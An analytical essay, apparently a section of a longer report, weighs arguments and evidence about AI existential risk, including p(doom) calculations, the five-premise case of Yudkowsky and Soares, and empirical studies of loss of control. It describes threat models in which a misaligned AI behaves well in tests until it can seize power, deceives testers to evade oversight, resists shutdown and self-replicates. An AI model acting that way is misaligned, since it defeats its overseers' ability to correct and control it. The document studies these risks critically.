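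The safeguards that could prevent extinction depend on how the disaster begins. Better alignment could stop one that starts with a system pursuing the wrong goal, but aligning a system with its user's wishes offers no protection when the user is a terrorist. Other disasters could begin with an organisation in which nobody takes responsibility, or with competitors who skip safety checks to get ahead.

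Suppose that one company's AI manages the electricity grids of most countries, and that a faulty update makes it shut down power stations.

| Step | What would have to happen | What could prevent it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | The update cuts off the power | Testing before release | Strong: software faults are common |
| Spread | Grids everywhere fail together, then communications and food deliveries | Different systems in different countries | Moderate: failures do spread through connected networks, but never yet worldwide |
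| Failed response | Nobody can restore power without the AI | Trained staff and manual controls | Depends on how far people have come to rely on the AI |
| Global catastrophe | The blackout lasts long enough to cause mass famine | Food reserves and local generators | Weak: there is no precedent |
| Extinction | Everyone dies, including people who never had electricity | Subsistence farming and scattered settlements | None |

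This route to extinction fails at the last step, because many subsistence farmers could survive a blackout. In this example, AI could cause a global catastrophe but is only an apparent extinction threat. A claim that something else would kill the farmers needs separate evidence.

The third step is the reason an off switch might not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching off a dangerous system works if people recognise the danger in time, can find every part of the system, and can stop it without causing something worse. The last condition is the problem here. The grid company may still have the switch and the legal right to use it, but if it no longer employs anyone who can run the grid by hand, switching off the AI prolongs the blackout.

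Several barriers may also fail for the same reason. For example, two monitoring programs built on the same model might miss the same faults.

Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can measure some of the steps that would come before it. If tests showed that operators noticed 90% of dangerous faults in time and stopped 80% of those they noticed, 28% would get through. This result might not apply well outside the tests, since operators who can handle a local failure may not cope with one that affects every country at once.

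### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most stories of AI catastrophe describe what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a *decisive* catastrophe: an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the other type, an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

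A decisive catastrophe has one source, a superintelligence that can reach almost every part of society and becomes harder to stop with each resource it gains. An accumulative catastrophe has many sources, each of which affects only some parts of society, and the danger comes from how the harms reinforce one another.

Kasirzadeh imagines a catastrophe in 2040 that does not require a superintelligence. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and rival blocs have divided the world economy. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In Liu and colleagues' terms, AI has both made the world more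 vulnerable and supplied the final hazard.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. Close connections make a worldwide collapse more likely, but they don't make it permanent. COVID-19 is an awkward example because it reached almost every country and civilisation survived. Like the grid example, the 2040 scenario falls short of extinction, because riots and wars would leave many people alive. To show irreversible collapse, it would still need an explanation of why the survivors could never rebuild.

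Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and proposes simulations and a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share warning signs. For decisive catastrophes, Kasirzadeh instead recommends central control of the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons. Monitoring would be most informative if researchers specified the danger levels in advance. Otherwise people could interpret any bad news as another step towards collapse.

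*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, and points out that they all assume AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence. Long blackouts and wars would probably interrupt that progress, because AI depends on data centres and chip factories. The assumption is easier to accept if people lose influence while everything keeps working.

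### When losing control would be existential

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control to machines without anyone being killed. Governments and companies now depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests even where no law requires it. If machines took over most of these roles, that reason would weaken, and so might people's formal means of control. The process would not require any single breakthrough in AI.

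Machines could make most decisions without causing an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Meaningful influence is the practical ability to set aims, challenge decisions and change the rules through suitable institutions. People can have that ability without supervising every action.

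Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply but keeps engineers who could take over. If the engineers retire and nobody replaces them, the council still has the legal right to dismiss the AI but can no longer do so safely. The city could still train new engineers, so the loss of control would be permanent only if something prevented people from ever doing that.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish, because people who had failed to regain influence for a hundred years might still succeed in the next hundred. A convincing argument would have to identify what would block every future attempt and explain why it would never break down or change.

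Whether permanent disempowerment would destroy most of humanity's prospects also depends on what life under the machines would be like. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0. If life under the machines is worth 5, the loss is 95%, which is an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. If the machines look after people so well that life is worth 60, the loss is 40%, which is below both thresholds. Someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes the future valuable would give the same comfortable life a much lower score. That disagreement is about values, so evidence about AI cannot settle it.

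Disempowered people would also be in danger of extinction, because they could not protect themselves if the machines stopped providing food or took over the land they lived on. Anyone who predicts extinction by this route has to explain why the machines would do either.

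## Would superintelligent machines almost certainly end humanity?

The best-known argument that superintelligent machines would almost certainly end humanity is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

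Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares chose the "if" in their book's title deliberately, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) points out. They are nearly certain that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but less certain that humanity will die, because they think governments could still agree not to build it. If there were, for example, a 60% chance that somebody builds it and a 95% chance that everyone then dies, the chance of extinction by this route would be 57%.

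In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. That figure has to allow for the possibility that companies try to build superintelligence and fail, so their probability of extinction if someone succeeds must be at least as high.

### The argument in five premises

1. A superintelligent machine would pursue goals persistently.
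2. Present training methods do not reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend.
3. With almost any other goals, the machine would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering.
4. It would win a conflict with humanity.
5. If the first such machine has the wrong goals, nobody gets a second try.

A machine can "pursue goals" in MIRI's sense without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, keeps working towards a win whatever its opponent does, and changes its plan whenever a move blocks it. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects in a world full of surprises must behave in much the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini cite Drexler's opposing view that people could build advanced AI without goals of this sort. Even if he is right, some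 companies would probably build systems with goals, because goals make a system useful for complicated work.

The second premise rests on how engineers make AI. They use an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers improve, rather than writing goals into the model, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for calories, so their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. Similarly, training a machine to win people's approval might give it a goal that fits their wishes only under the conditions of training.

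One weakness of the comparison is that natural selection had no intentions and never checked its results. Dog breeders had a goal, and they made dogs much gentler than wolves by choosing which animals to mate. AI developers can also examine a model's behaviour and retrain it. MIRI's answer, which would not apply to dogs, is that a capable machine with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until it could seize power, so good behaviour in tests proves little.

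Two ideas support the third premise. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, a machine can combine high intelligence with almost any final goal. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate aims help with many different final goals. For example, a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to buy computers, and it would prove more theorems if nobody switched it off.

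A superintelligent machine could kill people without hating them. MIRI suggests that it might use up the resources people live on, or kill them because they could build a rival superintelligence. It might also expand its factories so fast that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some people hope it would keep humanity alive as a trading partner, since even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

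Bales and colleagues describe the objection to both theses that the danger depends on the goals future machines will actually have, which may not be typical of all possible goals. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. That comparison works only if training picks a ticket more or less at random. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which could make goals close to human ones far more likely. MIRI would answer that goals close to human ones can also be fatal, because a goal that is harmless in a weak system may be deadly when a superintelligence pursues it without limit.

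To support the fourth premise, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as other people, and so do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, just as a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. Yudkowsky and Soares also return to chess. Predicting Stockfish's moves against a human is a "hard call" that nobody can make, but predicting that Stockfish will win is an "easy call".

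In chess, though, both sides start with the same pieces. A strong program can lose to a much weaker player if it starts with only a few pawns, and a superintelligence would start without an army, factories or power stations of its own. The RAND researchers' four conditions in the previous section raised the question of how much it could acquire before people noticed. Greater intelligence would help it meet those conditions, but nobody can work out from the definition of superintelligence how long that would take.

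### No second try

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. The second premise is only that training is unreliable, which would be true even of a method that works half the time. Engineers usually start with unreliable methods and improve them by watching things fail. To conclude that extinction is nearly certain, we therefore need a reason to think they could not do the same with superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave that reason in *AGI Ruin* in 2022, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

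He defends the premise at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), mostly with stories about engineering and war. In 1982 NASA sent new battery software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Ten years later NASA launched the Mars Observer, then lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The probable cause was fuel vapour that had built up in its pipes during eleven months without gravity, conditions that ground tests had not reproduced.

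Yudkowsky thinks tests of AI are limited because people can safely experiment only on machines that cannot kill everyone, and a machine that cannot seize power may behave differently from one that can.

In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, a commenter collected objections that several alignment researchers had made to earlier versions of the premise. Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing before it. Sam Marks pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to correct the problem. Joe Carlsmith wrote that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures". Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that people can learn nothing, but he maintains that they will not learn enough.

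The disagreement is therefore about how much lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Suppose a design starts with ten flaws, any one of which would be fatal in a superintelligence. Suppose also that tests on weaker systems have the same chance of revealing each flaw, independently of the others.

| Chance that tests reveal a given flaw | Chance that at least one fatal flaw remains |
|---|---|
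| 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |

All ten flaws are invented, but the table shows why people can agree that there is only one critical try and still disagree about whether it will almost certainly fail. They cannot work out which row is right from analogies with spacecraft.

The analogies also include successes. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before the faulty update. In Yudkowsky's third example, France had one chance to defend itself in 1940 and failed, but a commenter noted that Germany also had one chance, and its plan succeeded. Yudkowsky grants that space probes succeed more often than not. He thinks AI developers will do far worse because they understand their models much less well than NASA understands physics and chemistry. That is a good reason to expect a higher failure rate than NASA's, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to 100%.

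Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two agree about what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures, so more facts about present systems could settle their dispute only if those facts also bear on future ones.

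Some people who work on the problem hold a position between theirs. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Someone can consistently believe this and also believe that alignment is still unsolved for stronger systems.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other end, by asking how humanity might survive. They begin with a two-premise argument:

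1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

People survive if either premise is false, and Cappelen and his co-authors look for the most likely ways each might fail. They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. Their figures also cover the next few thousand years, so they are not comparable with forecasts for 2100.

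The first premise fails if a scientific barrier keeps AI from becoming powerful enough, which Cappelen and colleagues call a *technical plateau*. As evidence against a plateau, they cite the money and talent going into AI and its steady improvement. They add that even without superintelligence, millions of machines with roughly human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. Sceptics answer that language models cannot learn to plan just by getting bigger, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles might hold AI back for decades but not for millennia.

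The first premise also fails if humanity bans dangerous AI research, an outcome called a *cultural plateau*. A ban would be hard to achieve because governments do not agree that the danger is real, the rewards for continuing are enormous, and anyone who stops alone leaves the field to rivals. A serious accident might change their minds, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But small accidents may persuade nobody, and an accident large enough to persuade everyone is less likely. If a safeguard prevents an AI from destroying a city in 2030, people may miss the warning that would have led them to ban the system that kills everyone in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to turn any accidents that do occur into support for a ban, though they do not conclude that anyone should let accidents happen.

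If AI does become extremely powerful, people might still survive through *alignment*, which means that the machines' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. Indifference to people would be enough, but even an indifferent machine may compete with them for energy and land. And if an indifferent superintelligence left Earth without harming anyone, companies would build another one that they could use commercially.

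The remaining possibility is *oversight*, in which some machines do have reason to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, and small risks add up. A constant yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 20,000 to keep the total below 5% over a thousand years. *Resources for Chapter 10*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence without a catastrophe, so locking the machine away would not meet it.

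Risks do not have to stay constant, however. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to improve less smoothly. They think AI will sometimes gain new abilities before anyone has safeguards against them, and that enough of these dangerous periods would eventually be fatal. Whether they are right depends on how many such periods occur and how dangerous each one is.

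### From survival stories to p(doom)

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, *given that the ones before it in the list have failed*. Then

p(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o).

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for five imaginary people.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | p(doom) |
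|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine about each way of surviving, but by a factor of 6,561 about the chance of destruction. Someone who is less definite, and gives each way between 5% and 25%, ends up with a p(doom) between 32% and 81%. (*AI Survival Stories* prints the lower figure as 24%, a slip in the multiplication.)

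Cappelen and colleagues conclude that p(doom) is at least about 5%, and that anyone with a lower estimate must be very confident. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep p(doom) below 5%, that person must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work.

By the same calculation, a p(doom) of 99% requires the four ways of surviving to have an average chance of only about 0.25% each. Even the pessimist in the table gives them much higher chances. Yudkowsky and Soares need somewhat less confidence, because their claim assumes that somebody has built superintelligence, which rules out both plateaus. If alignment and oversight then have a 5% chance each, doom is 90% likely. For doom to be 99% likely, each could have only about a 0.5% chance. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons why alignment and oversight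 might fail, but those reasons don't show whether the chance of success is 0.5%, 10% or 30%.

They also think their method puts the burden on people who doubt the risk to explain how humanity will survive. This seems to overstate what the argument shows. If no one can give a convincing account of either survival or extinction, the reasonable response is uncertainty, and near-certainty of extinction is as hard to justify as near-certainty of survival.

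### Long chains and long lists

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that all five of its premises must be true for the conclusion to follow. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 99% each, it is 95%. To be 99.99% sure of the conclusion based on this argument, someone has to be about 99.998% sure of every premise.

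Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small if people treat connected steps as independent. If each of five premises has an 80% chance when considered alone, multiplying gives 33%. But if the first is true and a machine does pursue goals relentlessly, the others may become more likely. If they rise to 95% each, the result is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 65%. Forecasters made the same mistake about Donald Trump's nomination, as described earlier.

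The number of steps in the argument depends partly on how it is presented. Anyone can split the second premise into four smaller ones, give each a 90% probability, and so cut the premise's probability to 66% without learning anything new about AI. A single chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster. If a superintelligence had exactly the goals its owner intended, the argument above would fail, but the owner might still want to kill everyone.

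The survival stories have a similar problem, because they aren't independent of each other. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working when considered separately. If they were independent, the chance that both fail would be 25%. But alignment might fail because a machine has learned to deceive its testers, and the same deception would help it evade oversight. If oversight has only a 10% chance of working once alignment has failed, the chance that both fail is 45%. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking for conditional probabilities, but few people estimate these well.

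In a *disjunctive* argument, by contrast, only one item on a list has to be true. MIRI reasons this way when it writes that a superintelligence could simultaneously prepare many ways of taking over and would need only one to work. Ten independent methods with a 5% chance each would give it a 40% chance of success.

Long lists can easily exaggerate a risk because the items often depend on the same thing. If all ten methods require the machine to escape its developers' control first, and it has a 10% chance of escaping, the total risk cannot exceed 10%, even if more such methods are added. People also tend to give every item at least a percent or two, since ruling it out completely feels overconfident. A list of fifty vague possibilities at 2% each then seems to make disaster 64% likely, although its author may have no evidence for any of them.

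A useful check is to estimate the risk twice, once by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster and once by adding up the probabilities of the different routes to it. Someone who gets 5% the first way and 70% the second should look for a dependence they missed before trusting either answer.

### The intelligence explosion

Many accounts of superintelligence assume that machines will soon be able to design better machines, which will design still better ones, until they are far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this idea online in late 2008. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve fast enough for this to happen.

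In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Under ordinary exponential growth, with intelligence doubling every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Thorstad argues that the claim that intelligence will grow as fast as in Bostrom's model is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that a few years of rapid growth are not enough. He cites the von Foerster population formula, discussed in an earlier section, as a warning.

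Thorstad also points out that good ideas usually become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s the same amount produced fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more people and money into the work, as each unit of research effort became eighteen times less productive.

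In a simple model, suppose that machines' research effort grows in proportion to their intelligence, I, while the difficulty of the next improvement grows in proportion to Iᵇ. Then each doubling of intelligence takes 2ᵇ times as long as the one before.

- If b is −1, improvements get easier, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and growth explodes.
- If b is 0, the doubling time stays the same.
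- If b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, and growth slows down.

According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom assumes that machines become easier to improve as they grow more powerful. Thorstad thinks the past fifty years of computing suggest that they become harder to improve.

An explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find, because effort may grow faster than intelligence. Better machines could earn money to buy more chips and run more copies of themselves. If effort grows in proportion to Iᵃ, each doubling takes 2^(1 + b − a) times as long as the last, so with b at 0.5 the doublings speed up whenever a is above 1.5. Chips improved for decades even though ideas became harder to find, and copying AIs that do research would be a new way to increase effort. These AIs would still have to wait for experiments and factories. Nobody has good estimates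 of a and b for machines that do their own research.

The case for near-certain doom does not strictly need an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares think that machines comparable to a "moderately genius human" could defeat humanity, because they could copy themselves, coordinate closely and work without rest. But slower progress would weaken the fifth premise, because people would have more time to study systems that are dangerous but can still be stopped. One commenter on *The Problem* judged that three years of work on nearly human-level AI would reduce the chance of a takeover by about two-thirds, for example from 90% to 30%. Another doubted that anyone could say much about such a period with confidence.

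### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea of AI as a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

Part of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* is that delays after a method is invented would give society time to adapt. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, the invention has to become a useful product, and people then have to adopt it and change how they work.

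In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears about loss of control by distinguishing capability from power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable machine to become powerful more or less automatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and rules determine how much power a system has. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists some of the controls they have in mind, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program only the access it needs for its task. They also recommend making society more resilient, partly because drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

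This directly challenges the fourth premise, but people may choose to give machines power. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan himself foresaw company heads handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. If competitors do the same, refusing may become very expensive. A machine in that position would already be running some of the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, so it would not have to overcome them.

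oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035. She considers that the wrong question, and would ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Her essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that events have refuted, or soon will refute, some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

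Progress in 2026 supports her view on persuasion. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Progress in mathematics is even stronger evidence against an early technical plateau. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

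Other results are consistent with a gap between capability and usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. So AI can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years and still fall short on a research group's ordinary work. This gap may give institutions some time, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once it closes.

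Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can both be true. If nobody builds superintelligence in the foreseeable future, AI can remain a normal technology for that period, even if superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody built it. The two sides disagree more directly about whether people could control such a machine. A good record with weaker systems helps answer that question only to the extent that its lessons apply to superintelligence.

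### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Suppose someone finds an argument that makes doom 99.99% likely, the highest of the published figures in an earlier section. They think there is an 80% chance that the argument is sound. If it is not, they would put the probability of doom at 10%. By the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the particle collider, the total is

(0.9999 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82,

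or about 82%. Almost all of the distance from certainty comes from the 20% chance that the argument is wrong.

| Chance that the argument is sound | p(doom) if it is not | Overall p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 95% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 28% |

Someone who would put the chance of extinction at 10% if the argument were unsound must be about 98.9% sure that it is sound to reach 99% overall. That is a lot of confidence to place in five premises about machines that do not exist, especially when specialists who have studied the argument for years still reject some of them. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof".

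The danger can be large even if extinction is not almost certain. A sympathetic *Book Review* rewrites the book's title as "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies", and still concludes that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise. Someone who puts the risk at 28% could reach the same conclusion, since few people would board an aircraft with a 28% chance of crashing.

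The difference between an 82% and a 99.99% chance of extinction matters more for what people do besides refusing to build superintelligence. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards it because it doubts that even a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would find a solution in time. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving superintelligence would find almost nothing except a halt worth attempting, while someone who puts the chance at 18% would also have good reason to fund research in case the halt fails.

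## What does evidence from existing AI systems show?

Some critics call the claim that AI will end humanity unscientific because they think no evidence could ever show whether it is true. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this objection in a June 2023 manifesto (Guzman, 2023). Andreessen (2023) asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were getting close to the danger. He complained that people who warn of extinction mostly leave these questions unanswered, apart from replying "You can't prove it won't happen!"

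These are reasonable questions, because if someone would believe in a danger whatever happened, their belief is no evidence of it. But Andreessen's view that people will own and control AI "like any other technology" is also partly a forecast about machines that do not exist yet. Nobody can safely test it on a superintelligence either.

### Why nobody can test the last step

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that people should not test directly whether AI causes extinction unless they are already confident that it doesn't, because if it does, the test would kill everyone. Even less direct tests usually require more powerful AI, which adds to any risk. Testing the danger from mirror bacteria poses the same problem. The difficulty of testing safely doesn't show whether either danger is real.

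When an experiment is too dangerous, scientists can sometimes use theory instead, as physicists did when they calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air. Kovarik and colleagues asked whether this could work for AI. They considered the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. They call this "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and ask only what a mathematical model would have to contain to help test it.

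They explain the idea with a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test Bob's argument, however accurate its other numbers are. For AI, they conclude that a useful model needs at least these features:

- The things people care about cannot be simple labels. A model in which the machine chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying what harm is.
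- The machine can take apart almost anything around it for resources.
- Some of the possible outcomes represent human extinction.
- The machine has some way round its restrictions, such as copying itself or acting through people.

To answer rigorously, experts must also work out the machine's best strategy and prove that it is the best. They can do that for some versions of poker but not for the real world, and each feature on the list makes it harder. A model simple enough to analyse may therefore leave out what matters. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

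That conclusion is mainly about proof. The list comes from one argument for extinction, which concerns machines with unlimited power to pursue their goals. Such machines may never exist. People can still gather evidence about parts of the question, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting it into smaller problems.

### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that events have already tested the claim and it has done badly, which is almost the opposite of Andreessen's objection. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Sixty years later, El Louadi writes, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, machines with their own strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that engineers could not fix, so people should consider a near-term catastrophe less likely. Nobody can consistently make both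 objections, because if sixty years without an explosion count against the theory, it is at least partly testable.

How much sixty years without an intelligence explosion count against the theory depends on when it predicts one. Suppose someone in 1965 gave a 10% credence to an explosion being possible. If they thought one had a 90% chance of starting by 2025 if it was possible, its absence should cut their credence to about 1%. If they thought that chance was only 5%, their credence should fall only to about 9.5%. Good expected an explosion to come from a machine that could design machines better than people can, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine came close. The smaller reduction therefore seems more appropriate.

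El Louadi also argues that AI research is giving diminishing returns. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores on such a test can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

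### The steps that researchers can test

Although nobody can test extinction itself, researchers can test many of the steps that might lead to it, which is why pathway-and-barrier analysis treats each step separately. For example, they can find out:

- whether a training method gives a system goals its makers did not intend;
- whether a system can copy itself to another computer and keep running there;
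- whether it tries to stop people from switching it off;
- whether its operators notice dangerous behaviour in time to stop it;
- whether a safeguard that worked on one generation of models still works on the next.

The item about safeguards partly answers Andreessen's question about what would falsify the hypothesis. Many people who fear extinction expect safeguards to fail as systems become more capable. If the same safeguards kept working through several generations, that would be evidence against their view, but it would not refute it, because they expect the worst failures only when a machine is powerful enough to win against humans.

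It is much easier to show that a system sometimes misbehaves than that it never will. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem". Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate p that this result does not exclude satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

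which makes p about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and would need about three billion clean hours to demonstrate that by testing alone. Navaie offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, because nobody has the records that would justify a particular target for AI.

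The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Navaie warns that an advanced system might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so even a pass would be hard to interpret.

Researchers could make the evidence more reliable by checking each other's work, but they seem to do so rarely. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Only one person classified the papers, and because the sample is small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

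### Nineteen studies of eight properties

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded experiments that bear on whether developers could lose control of an AI system, meaning that they could no longer reliably predict or steer it. They chose 19 studies and looked for eight properties that other writers consider important to a loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

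They judged each assessment on three kinds of validity:

- *Construct validity* is whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to measure. If a model blocks a shutdown only because it has misunderstood its instructions, the experiment has not measured self-preservation.
- *Content validity* is whether it covers the whole property. An experiment on sudden threats of shutdown leaves out a system that slowly gathers resources to protect itself.
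- *External validity* is how far the finding holds outside the experiment.

Three authors separately scored each kind as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided its final score. If any of the three final scores is "insufficient", the evidence is *speculative*. If none is, and at least two are "reasonable", the evidence makes the property *highly plausible* if the experiment found it and *highly implausible* if it didn't. Otherwise, the evidence makes the property *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*.

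Uuk and colleagues then weighed the studies of each property against each other. Two studies tested whether AI systems can replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues found evidence that they can, while Black and colleagues found evidence that existing models fall short. Both studies scored "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria, so the first makes self-replication weakly plausible and the second makes it weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues therefore rated the property "speculative" overall.

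The table shows the verdict on each property, and what Uuk and colleagues think it would have been with stricter or more generous scoring.

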